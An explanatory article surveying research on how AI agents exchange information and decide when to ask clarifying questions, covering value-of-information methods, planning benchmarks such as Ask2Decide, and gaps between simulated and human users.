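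Agents that send only a recommended action can lose even more. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task in which two agents hold alternate pieces of a chain of evidence. If they exchange probabilities, each message adds one new piece until the last probability reflects them all, but if they exchange only their preferred actions, every message repeats the first agent's choice. In one three-message version, a quarter of the time that choice differs from the one the full evidence supports. Probabilities work in this task because each combination of evidence produces a different number, which the receiver can decode. They would not work for the connectors, where every combination produces 50%.

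### Why asking first can save so much

In the lookup task, one agent has a manual that lists K error codes and whether each one means a machine needs service. This agent doesn't know which code has come up, but another agent does.

If that agent must send one message before hearing the code, the message must work for every code. There are 2^K possible manuals but only 2^(K−1) different messages of K − 1 bits, so at least two manuals must share a message. Those two manuals differ on some code, and if that code comes up, the receiver will be wrong for one of them. The message therefore needs K bits to ensure that the receiver is always right.

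Allowing the receiver a few mistakes shortens the message only slightly. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, proves that the required length still grows in proportion to K. The argument in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) can be used to calculate a minimum. If the entries are random and the receiver may be wrong with probability ε, the message needs at least K(1 − H(ε)) bits, where H(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. For 64 codes and a 1% error rate, the minimum is 59 bits.

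If the agent with the error code speaks first, it can name the code in about log₂ K bits, and the reply takes one more. For K = 64, naming the code takes 6 bits, so the whole exchange takes 7 bits instead of 64.

| Codes in the manual | Bits in a single message | Bits if the other agent asks first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

Asking a question therefore also fills a gap in the partner's knowledge, because the partner learns which of its many facts is relevant. This works only if the asker knows what it needs, which Dan did not until he noticed the mushroom problem.

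Chu and Shen tested the idea with 100 manuals, half with 16 codes and half with 64. They limited messages to a total of 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The results were the same for both Qwen models.

| | Only the asker knows the code | Both agents know the code |
|---|---|---|
| One message, no question | 74 of 100 correct | 100 of 100 correct |
| Question first | 100 of 100 correct | 100 of 100 correct |

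The second column shows that the single message failed because its sender didn't know the code. A fixed rule filled that message with the first seven entries in the manual, which included the right one in only 29 cases. Guessing in the other 71 would have brought the total to about 65 correct answers. The models did somewhat better, perhaps because exactly half the codes in each manual required service, so they could infer something about the rest from the seven entries. When the models chose the entries themselves, they sent fewer than would fit and got only 66 and 69 right.

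### A shorter code removes the advantage

The single message failed partly because each entry, written like "E017=1", used about seven tokens to convey one bit. Chu and Shen therefore tried hexadecimal, in which each digit stands for four yes-or-no entries. A complete 64-code manual and the separately sent error code then took 28 to 33 tokens, well under the limit. On 50 of the manuals, the larger Qwen model got every answer right with this format, just as it did when one agent asked first.

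This is consistent with the mathematics, because 64 bits is a very short message if the sender encodes it well. Asking also required three model calls instead of one. With labelled entries, the larger model used about 12,200 tokens per case when it asked first, compared with 4,700 for the single message, even though the messages were shorter when it asked. An AI team with compact messages and a small manual has little reason to ask.

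An agent can also fail to ask. A third model, Gemma 4 E4B, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges. It got 35 answers right when it was supposed to ask first, compared with 37 for the single message. It answered correctly in all 16 cases where both the code and the right entry arrived. The smaller Qwen model also occasionally sent an empty question. The model giving the final answer then had no basis for one and should have reported 50% confidence, but it usually reported certainty.

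Larger models have also had trouble benefiting from a conversation. Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PingEval*, gave pairs of agents a fixed number of tokens to divide into 2 to 16 turns. Most models did no better with more turns, and they did worse in games where one agent had to identify a picture from the other's description. Extra turns should never hurt, because the agents can split the same message into pieces. The models often stopped early. In one of the picture games, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average. People playing a similar game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time with about 60 words in total. The comparison is rough because they had no word limit but had to choose among more pictures.

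### Misreading a complete message

A larger lookup task used a manual with 1,024 codes. The whole manual and the error code fit into about 250 tokens in hexadecimal, so the larger Qwen model had all the information it needed. It still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. When one agent asked first, the model got all 25 right.

Reading such a message takes careful counting. To find entry 700, the model has to locate the 175th of 256 digits and decode the right one of the four entries that digit encodes. When Chu and Shen reran the same 25 prompts with the limit on the model's reasoning raised from 4,096 tokens to 32,768, the model got all 25 right. Only three answers changed, so the error rate is uncertain. But the messages were the same in both runs, so missing information can't explain the earlier errors.

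*MT-PingEval* limited what agents could say, but longer messages can make performance worse. Shi and colleagues had pairs of agents solve mazes, with each agent able to see only half of the map. GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole map. When each agent received its partner's full response, the pairs solved almost none.

Short probability reports did not guarantee success either. Three of the four models Shi and colleagues tested did no better exchanging stated probabilities than exchanging recommended moves. The researchers then trained a small program on other mazes to correct the stated probabilities before they were passed on, and success rates after four rounds at least doubled. Part of this gain had little to do with better communication, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, overruling any report that favored up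 or left worked about as well as the trained correction.

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that agents gather information but fail to combine it. On their simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number among lists held by different agents, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for success. This is weaker evidence than an audit of the messages, because an agent that never received the largest number could still earn partial credit for a close answer.

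### From synthetic tasks to people

The limits on what a message format can convey apply to people as much as to machines. If a person and an AI told each other only "50%", neither would be any closer to knowing whether the connectors matched. The scores are a less reliable guide to human-AI teams. The models were small, and a leading model of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes reading a long table. The tasks were also artificial, because agents chose facts from a numbered list and a program copied them exactly, so nobody could describe a fact badly or misremember it.

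The agents also knew the rules that generated the evidence, which human-AI teams usually don't. The correction for the shared inspection works only if the team knows what everyone has seen and that the sensors err independently. Without such knowledge, combining the agents' probabilities can make decisions worse, even if each agent is calibrated, meaning that events it considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the least accurate agent, unless it essentially always follows the same agent. The rule can safely make an exception when another agent is completely certain.

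Experts do misjudge how much an AI's information overlaps with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. This shows that people can fail to use a helpful message. It doesn't show that facts are a better format than probabilities, because the predictions and the extra information had different content. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for a decision, but the decisions of people who saw those predictions captured only about 30%.

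People would also struggle with the format that made asking unnecessary. Few technicians could find error code 700 in a string of 256 hexadecimal digits, and few would want to read 1,024 labelled entries. An AI that holds the manual should therefore usually ask which code the technician has before sending anything. But the technician may not have a code and may know only that the machine is making a strange noise.

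## An assistant that weighs each question against its cost

When a technician can report only a strange noise, the AI could guess the fault or ask questions until it is sure, but the technician has other work to do. Dong and colleagues turned the value of information into a procedure that a language model can follow in such cases. They call it clarify-or-commit, because at each turn the agent either asks a question or commits to a final action. Each turn has six steps:

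1. The model proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
2. It states a belief by giving a probability to each possible fault, or to each thing the user might want.
3. For each question, it simulates the user's answer under each possibility. Together with the belief, this gives the probability of each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and estimates its belief again.
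5. From these estimates, it calculates each question's value of information and subtracts the cost of asking to get the question's net value.
6. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise, or if it has reached its maximum number of questions, it acts.

Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.5 to a loose belt as the cause of the noise, 0.3 to a worn bearing and 0.2 to a blocked fan. The right repair is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question costs 0.5. If the AI acts now, it will repair the belt, for an expected value of 5.

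| Question | If yes | If no | Average value after the answer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the noise stop with the belt off? | Belt for certain: 10 | Bearing 0.6, fan 0.4: 6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Is air coming out of the vent? | Belt 0.625, bearing 0.375: 6.25 | Fan for certain: 10 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Did the noise start this week? | No change: 5 | No change: 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

The AI asks about the belt, and the technician says the noise continues without it. Repairing the bearing is now worth 6. The vent question would remove the remaining uncertainty, so its net value has risen to 10 − 6 − 0.5 = 3.5. The AI asks it and then makes the repair.

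### Four simpler rules

Dong and colleagues compared this procedure with four others. One agent never asked questions, another always asked a fixed number, and a third decided for itself when it was ready to act. The fourth stated its confidence as a percentage and kept asking until that percentage passed a threshold the researchers had tuned.

The agents worked on four kinds of task. They guessed which of 100 animals someone had in mind, and a correct guess was worth 1. They diagnosed which of 15 conditions a patient had, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. They also predicted which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five earlier choices, and shopped online using requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt" without a size or color. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025.

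The table compares clarify-or-commit with whichever other method did best. Scores for animals and diagnoses combine ten animal games and one diagnosis, and the maximum is 20.

| Task and cost per question | GPT-4.1 | Its best rival | Gemini | Its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diagnoses, 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 7.38 | 5.96 |
| Animals and diagnoses, 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
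| Flights, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Flights, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Shopping, 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Shopping, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Clarify-or-commit was best or tied for best in nine of these 12 comparisons. Dong and colleagues report 18 of 20 conditions, but they don't list the 20, and their tables show five cases in which a rival did better. Still, the comparison favors the rivals, because the researchers chose each rival's best setting after seeing the scores, which nobody deploying an assistant could do.

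### Which margin to believe

The abstract gives the largest gain as 1.36 points, but the text reports that clarify-or-commit scored 14.14 against 11.49, a gain of 2.65. That larger gain is only over the best confidence threshold, using GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01 per question. An agent that always asked every question it was allowed (20 for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis) scored 14.40, so clarify-or-commit came second.

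The assistant lost because it stopped asking questions too early in the animal games. It asked about 12 questions per game and was right 76% of the time, compared with 87% for the agent that asked 20. The eight extra questions carried a penalty of about 0.08 per game, but the gain in accuracy added 0.11 to the expected score.

The figure of 1.36 does compare clarify-or-commit with every rival. It comes from a separate set of results for Gemini on the animals and diagnoses:

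| Cost per question | Best rival | Its score | Clarify-or-commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never asking | 0 | −0.96 |

The gain here is 1.36 at a cost of 0.05, but only 0.26 in the main results for the same model, task and cost. The method probably helps at low costs, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

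In the last row, Gemini did worse than an agent that never asks, which suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions. The method depends on accurate estimates. An agent that has them asks only when it expects to gain, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks.

### Why one confidence threshold is not enough

The best rule in the table changes with the cost of asking, so a threshold tuned for one setting may be wrong for another. The best rule also depends on the stakes, as Dong and colleagues illustrate with two conversations in which each question cost 0.05 and the threshold was 90%.

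In an animal game, the threshold agent asked 17 questions before it was confident enough to guess an alpaca. The clarify-or-commit agent made the same correct guess after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident. Nine more questions would have lowered its score by 0.45, which is also the most that certainty could have added to its expected score.

In one diagnosis, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome. The clarify-or-commit agent asked four more and correctly changed its diagnosis to constipation. With 10 points at stake, removing the last 10% of doubt could add a whole point, as much as asking 20 questions would deduct.

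A single confidence score also may not show what the assistant is unsure about. An assistant booking a flight may doubt that the website will work, or it may not know which flight the traveller wants. The traveller can help only with the choice of flight. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models were better at seeking clarification when they rated their confidence in an action separately from their uncertainty about the request.

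### Wrong beliefs, unknown payoffs and missing possibilities

Clarify-or-commit needs no confidence threshold, but it depends on the model's own probabilities. Suppose the AI had given the belt a probability of 0.96, the bearing 0.03 and the fan 0.01. It would then value the belt question at only 0.3, less than its cost, and would tighten the belt without asking. If the belt is at fault only half the time, the AI will be wrong half the time.

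Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where mistakes were more serious. With the method, GPT-4.1 still got 78% of diagnoses right after about eight questions, the same accuracy as with a fixed ten.

Someone also has to set the payoffs and the cost of a question. If the right repair were worth 1 instead of 10, the belt question would again be worth 0.3, and the AI would guess. In the experiments, the researchers gave the agent the same values they used to score it. A real user is unlikely to know how many points to deduct for an interruption, although a designer may find that number easier to think about than a confidence threshold.

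The most serious problem occurs when the true answer is missing from the list of possibilities. Suppose the noise comes from a bolt rattling inside the machine. The technician truthfully says that the noise continues with the belt off and that air is coming out of the vent. These answers rule out the belt and the fan, so the AI becomes certain that the bearing is worn. It sees no value in asking more questions and replaces a good bearing. In Dong and colleagues' animal games and diagnoses, the list always included the right answer, so the experiments couldn't reveal this failure.

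In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) instead use a method called REVOIR, in which the model proposes the possibilities and revises them as the conversation continues. The model can still miss the right possibility, but it can add it later. They tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. Without the examples, it satisfied about half, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions.

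On a set of ambiguous factual questions, methods that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4 mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many. Giving an ordinary agent more time to reason was no substitute. Above a low level of reasoning effort, it asked very few clarifying questions and seemed to use the extra effort to improve its answer to a question it might have misunderstood.

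### Questions about a tool's settings

An assistant that operates software has a ready-made list of possibilities. To send a text, for example, it must fill in three parameters: a recipient, a phone number and a message. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tracks its uncertainty about such parameters.

In their example, a user asks the assistant to call Alex from work. The user's contacts include two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so asking "which Alex?" would waste the user's time. The user then wants to text Maya about party supplies. This time the assistant should ask which number to use, because Maya has both a home number and a work number, and the default would send the message to her work phone.

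When a parameter has a fixed list of options, the agent treats them as equally likely. Suppose a command has two missing parameters, one with three options and one with two, so each complete command has a probability of 1/6. Settling the three-way choice raises the probability of the best command to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. Settling the two-way choice raises it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. The agent therefore asks about the three-way choice. Asking about a parameter carries no penalty the first time, but a growing penalty applies when the agent returns to it.

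Assigning equal probabilities avoids relying on the model's stated beliefs, but it discards useful knowledge, such as the fact that people rarely book dinner for 10 a.m. The agent also considers only whether a command is right, so it treats opening the wrong file as just as serious an error as deleting it. Fixed constants still determine when it stops asking.

With GPT-4o, Suri and colleagues' agent got 59.7% of software commands right on ambiguous requests, compared with 42.9% to 55.7% for the other methods. The reported improvement of 7% to 39% is relative, and the absolute gain is 4 to 17 percentage points. The agent asked 1.4 questions per task, while the other methods asked 2.1 to 3.4. But it still asked about one question per task when the request left nothing out.

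### Two questions that are worthless alone

Clarify-or-commit looks only one question ahead, so it can fail when the agent needs two answers before either is useful. Suppose an AI must decide whether to ship a connector that has a 50% chance of matching the customer's order. Shipping a match is worth 10, shipping a mismatch is worth −10, and holding the shipment is worth 0. The AI can ask the customer which type they ordered and the warehouse which type arrived. Each question subtracts 1 from the payoff.

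| Whom the AI asks | Probability of a match afterwards | Value of the best action | Value after paying for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The customer | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| The warehouse | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 on average | 3 |

Asking either question alone would lose the AI a point, so it asks neither and holds every shipment. An agent that looked two questions ahead would ask both and gain 3 points on average.

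Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five possible questions and two answers to each, the model must re-estimate its belief 10 times to look one question ahead and 110 times to look two ahead. REVOIR has the same weakness, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call its estimate "tractable but myopic". If one person knew both facts, the AI could avoid the problem by asking them whether the connectors matched.

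### Learning without asking

In Dong and colleagues' method, an agent that doesn't ask must make its final decision immediately. But a user may correct a mistake without being asked, so REVOIR adds the value of a likely correction to the value of acting. When simulated users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR with Llama 3.1 8B asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both rose for every other method tested. This approach is better suited to drafting an email, which the user can still correct, than to sending one.

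An agent may also learn the answer by watching its partner. Mirsky, Macke and colleagues (2020), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, studied this in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent works with a partner without a plan agreed in advance. In their simulation, a worker walks to one of several workstations, and a helper must bring the right tool there from a toolbox. The helper doesn't know which station the worker has chosen. It can ask, but asking uses up a step for both of them.

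In one example with three stations, the helper takes six steps to reach the toolbox, whichever tool it will collect. Until it gets there, the answer to a question wouldn't change what it does.

| Stations the helper must tell apart | Longest the worker's route can fit both | Is it worth asking? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 steps | Yes, at step 6 if still unsure |
| 1 and 3 | 3 steps | No |
| 2 and 3 | 5 steps | No |

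If the worker is going to station 3, the helper will be able to tell from the worker's route before it has to choose a tool. The route may also show by then whether the worker is going to station 1 or 2, so asking at the start could waste a step. But if the helper still can't tell at step 6, it should ask, because otherwise it must wait or risk taking the wrong tool. A question is useful only if the answer would change the helper's next action and the helper can't learn the answer in time by watching.

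These times are worst cases, and a question may not be worth asking if the worst case is unlikely. In *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) therefore calculate how long the worker's destination will stay unclear on average. In one of their examples, the worker could take up to five steps before its route shows which of two goals it has, but on average it takes two or three.

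The helper also chooses what to ask, such as "Is your goal station 1, 3 or 5?" In tests on 100 layouts with 50 workstations each, it did about as well as simpler methods when naming more stations added no cost, and much better when each named station added to the cost. As that added cost rose from 0 to 0.5, the helper asked 23% fewer questions.

All this depends on the worker always taking a shortest route. Whenever the worker takes a step that isn't on a shortest route to a station, the helper in the 2021 study rules that station out completely. If the worker detours for coffee, the helper could rule out the right station and might then bring the wrong tool without asking.

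## A planner that must question an operator

Clarify-or-commit relies on a model's own estimates of what a question is worth, and those estimates can be wrong. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used an optimization solver to calculate how much each missing fact matters, so they could check whether agents ask about the right ones. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing trucks, assigning nurses and blending candy. In each, the records are incomplete or out of date, and only an operator has the missing information.

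The AI agent receives a short request, for example to plan this morning's rides with the shortest total distance. It also gets records of addresses, distances, time windows and vehicle capacities. The operator, played by a person or a language model, has a few notes about today that aren't in the records, for example that a truck has broken down or a nurse's certificate has lapsed. The agent can question the operator, run a solver and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. A separate program, the judge, scores every plan against the true conditions. The agent never receives the score.

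The operator can send up to 15 messages but answers only questions about specific objects, such as when vehicle 1 must return. Otherwise the agent could ask about any other constraints and receive every note at once.

### Regret as a measure of a question's worth

Write f(x; θ) for the cost of plan x when θ is the true problem, and z(θ) for the lowest cost of any plan that works. The loss of a plan is:

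ℓ(x; θ) = 1 if the plan is infeasible, meaning that nobody could carry it out under θ

ℓ(x; θ) = min{1, (f(x; θ) − z(θ)) / |z(θ)|} otherwise

A route 20% longer than the best one has a loss of 0.2, and a route that breaks a rule has a loss of 1.

Now let h be a hidden fact and S the set of other hidden facts that the agent already knows. The problem θ_S is the one in the records after correcting them for the facts in S. An agent that hasn't asked about h doesn't know whether it faces θ_S or θ_{S∪{h}}, but it has to choose one plan. The regret of not knowing h is:

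Δ_h(S) = min over x of max{ℓ(x; θ_S), ℓ(x; θ_{S∪{h}})}

The solver uses minimax regret, which means it takes the worse of the two losses for each plan and finds the plan where that loss is smallest. For example, the shortest plan might be 100 km but bring a vehicle back at 11:00, while the shortest plan that brings it back by 10:00 might be 135 km.

| | Loss if the vehicle can stay out | Loss if it must be back by 10:00 | Worse of the two |
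|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km plan | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 135 km plan | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

The regret is 0.35. If the same plan were best in both cases, the regret would be 0 and asking could not improve the decision.

Unlike the value of information, regret doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities. This lets a solver calculate it exactly, but it also means that a high regret doesn't always justify a question. An agent that saw only a 5% chance of an early return would choose the 100 km plan, and not asking would raise its expected loss by only 0.05. Regret is an upper limit on what the answer can be worth on average. (*One More Turn, Less Regret (2026)* uses the same word for the performance of a whole clarification dialogue.)

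A fact can also lower profit without being worth asking about. In the candy task, the best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the recorded price of glucose syrup were correct, but the same blend is best at either price, so the regret is 0. The recorded price of maltose is also wrong, and that error changes the best blend, with a regret of 0.093.

### Two vehicles and a ride limit

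In one task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door, a service known as dial-a-ride. The table shows three of the operator's facts.

| Fact missing from the records | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows every other fact |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |
| No ride may last longer than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |

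An agent that has only the records should ask about vehicle 1, because its earlier return makes the shortest workable plan 35% longer. The best plan is the same whether or not the fact about vehicle 2 is true, even though that fact sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin, meaning that it has the same form as a relevant fact but concerns another object and does not affect the best plan.

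The ride limit doesn't matter at first because a best plan based on the records already keeps every ride within 25 minutes. Once the agent accounts for the other facts, the shortest plan breaks the limit, and obeying it adds 14% to the distance. An agent that had only the records and looked one question ahead would see no reason to ask about ride times.

### First plans with and without the missing facts

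Tang and colleagues tested four language models on all 43 tasks with a simulated operator. In the full-information condition, each model received every hidden fact at the start and submitted a single plan.

| | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | First-plan loss | Loss with full information | Final-plan loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
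| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

With full information, only 5% to 28% of plans were infeasible. For every model, the hidden facts added more to the loss than its difficulties in modeling and solving the problem. DeepSeek also did poorly on the larger tasks, where its average loss was 0.59 even with full information.

The models could ask questions without penalty within the message limit, and they had been told that their first plan would be the one carried out. They still usually asked far fewer than 15 questions, and GLM asked none on most tasks.

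### Did the models ask about the right facts?

An agent that could tell which facts mattered would learn more relevant facts than twins before its first plan. The last two rows count only facts the agent asked about, because the operator sometimes volunteered facts.

| | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts learned | 52% | 39% | 43% | 3% |
| Twins learned | 41% | 32% | 38% | 0% |
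| Relevant facts asked about | 39% | 36% | 36% | 2% |
| Twins asked about | 27% | 31% | 29% | 0% |

The three models that regularly asked questions showed only a weak preference for relevant facts. Learning half of those facts is not enough, because missing one can make a whole plan infeasible. The tasks average about three relevant facts, and an agent that learned each one independently with probability 0.52 would learn all three only 14% of the time.

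The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the models. The solver calculates regret from the operator's actual note, which the agent hasn't seen. Vehicle 2 is due back at 10:40, but before asking, the agent can't rule out 9:30, which might well have changed the plan. An ideal agent would therefore also ask some questions about twins, even though the answers turn out to be useless. This doesn't explain why the models missed about half or more of the relevant facts.

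On 17 of the larger tasks, all three models learned twins slightly more often than relevant facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these, up from 3.3 on the easiest tasks, but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Tang and colleagues conclude that asking more questions is not the same as asking the right ones. But the larger tasks have many more flights, ships or clients to ask about, and the researchers didn't vary the number of questions on the same task, so the results don't show that extra questions are useless.

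The researchers suggest using a solver to rank possible questions. In the dial-a-ride task, an agent could move each vehicle's return forward in turn, solve the problem again each time, and ask first about the vehicle that changes the plan most. The agent would still have to think of the possible change, which is harder for an unwritten rule than for a time already in the records. The researchers haven't tested such an agent.

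### QuestBench and a single missing fact

Earlier benchmarks made the choice of question simpler. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, gave models problems with one missing fact and a list of questions to choose from. For example, to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, the model should ask how many she had at the start. The other problems involved chains of logical rules or stacks of blocks.

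OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question on 98% of math problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but on only 50% of the logic problems. The best score on the block problems was 47%. When Li and colleagues counted only the logic problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, its score for choosing the question hardly changed, so trouble with the logic itself doesn't explain the low scores.

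These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the problems to several missing facts and found that newer models had nearly mastered the original math but still had difficulty with logic. When a problem lacked two facts, no model picked exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time, and models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Stopping too early on Ask2Decide is consistent with this underestimation.

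QuestBench classifies each missing fact as necessary or unnecessary, while Ask2Decide also measures how much worse a plan could be without it. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Ask2Decide because it hides requirements from business planning problems, such as whether a courier has to return to the depot. But it labels each requirement's importance by judgment instead of calculating it, and it scores whether the agent recovered the requirements, not the plan the agent would have made.

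### What a second attempt hides

Tang and colleagues use the first plan to measure how well an agent asks, because the agent learns from a rejection that something about today is different, and often which part of the plan is wrong. GLM barely asked, and 98% of its first plans were infeasible, but after up to two revisions this fell to 58%. The other three models had first-plan losses between 0.60 and 0.82, but their final losses were within 0.03 of each other, so the final plans alone would make them look equally good at asking.

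Revisions helped mostly on the smaller tasks. On the 17 larger ones, all four models still had final losses of 0.77 to 0.82.

The final score matters in an office where someone reviews each plan before using it. But in this study, a program helped the operators with that review by checking each plan against the true conditions. Without that help, a busy dispatcher might not notice that vehicle 1 will be late until the driver calls.

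### How people answered

To learn how people play the operator, Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 participants on 22 of the smaller tasks, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. Participants read the notes, answered questions in their own words, and accepted or rejected plans. The researchers compared the participants' 321 replies with those of a default simulated operator, a language model that received the same notes and answering rules in a single prompt. They then built a calibrated operator to imitate the participants more closely.

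| | People | Default operator | Calibrated operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Facts per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Left out the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans feasible | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Final-plan loss | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people often said only that it wouldn't work, or gave a hint. But the default operator nearly always supplied the missing fact, so the agent could repair its plan without asking.

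Yet this large difference in replies had little effect on the final plans, and the differences in loss could easily be due to chance. First plans differed more. Perhaps surprisingly, they were infeasible less often in sessions with people (33%) than in runs with the default operator (48%). A simulated operator can therefore make one part of a task too hard and another part too easy.

The 43% measures how people behave when they read facts from a list. The participants had the notes, the plan check and an optional helper that could point out which note a question concerned, in place of a dispatcher's or head nurse's expertise. A real expert has to remember that vehicle 1 is due back early and realize that the agent doesn't know it. Experts may forget more than the participants did, but they may also explain more, because they will have to work with the plan.

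The answering rule may also have contributed. Participants were told to answer only specific questions, and some may have thought that a wrong plan didn't count as one. The default operator had the same rule and still gave the fact, so the rule doesn't explain why participants differed from it, but people might share more without the rule.

### Building and checking the calibrated operator

The calibrated operator writes each reply in three steps:

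1. A program randomly chooses the kind of reply, its length and the maximum number of facts, in the proportions seen among nine of the participants. After a wrong plan, for example, it decides whether to reject, hint or correct.
2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about.
3. The language model writes the reply, using people's replies from other tasks as examples of style.

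Tang and colleagues had it answer at the 321 points in the conversations where a person had replied. Across 11 measures, such as length and repetition, its average relative difference from people was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the default operator. Only 1.1% of its answers to test questions were wrong or invented. A script that asked about every note in turn reached the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks. It failed on the other task because the operator mentioned a football match but didn't say that the person couldn't attend.

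The match is close partly because the researchers kept the best of several versions and because the 321 replies include the ones they had used for calibration.

A more serious problem is that they compared only the final plans with those from human sessions, while the benchmark's main score is for the first plan. In a later run with the calibrated operator, DeepSeek's first plans were infeasible on 16 of 24 tasks (67%), compared with 33% when it worked with people on nearly the same tasks. The comparison is rough because the solver and some of the operator's checks had changed in between, and the rate with the default operator also rose, from 48% to 58%. But it suggests that the rates of 58% to 98% for the four models may be too high for work with real people. The main finding holds up better, since giving the agent every fact in the first message reduced infeasible first plans from 33% to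 6% in the human study.

The ban on broad questions probably raises the failure rate as well. In a real office, "Is anything different today?" would be a sensible first question, and a dispatcher would probably mention vehicle 1 in reply. In Ask2Decide, the agent gets no information from asking it. The ban prevents an agent from collecting every fact without thinking about the plan, but a low score can then come from a rule that few workplaces have. Allowing broad questions wouldn't prevent every failure, since people don't think of everything when asked one.

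Each model ran each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. The 95% intervals for first-plan loss are 0.67 to 0.91 for Gemini and 0.70 to 0.93 for DeepSeek.

### Simulated users in other experiments

Customer-service experiments have found similar gaps. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping requests to one AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person would just ask for help with a return. When the customer volunteers the order number, the test can't show whether the agent would have known to ask for it.

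*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector (2026)* also compares 998 pairs of real and model-written messages. According to a language-model judge, the two kinds differed more in the pacing of information than in brevity or informality.

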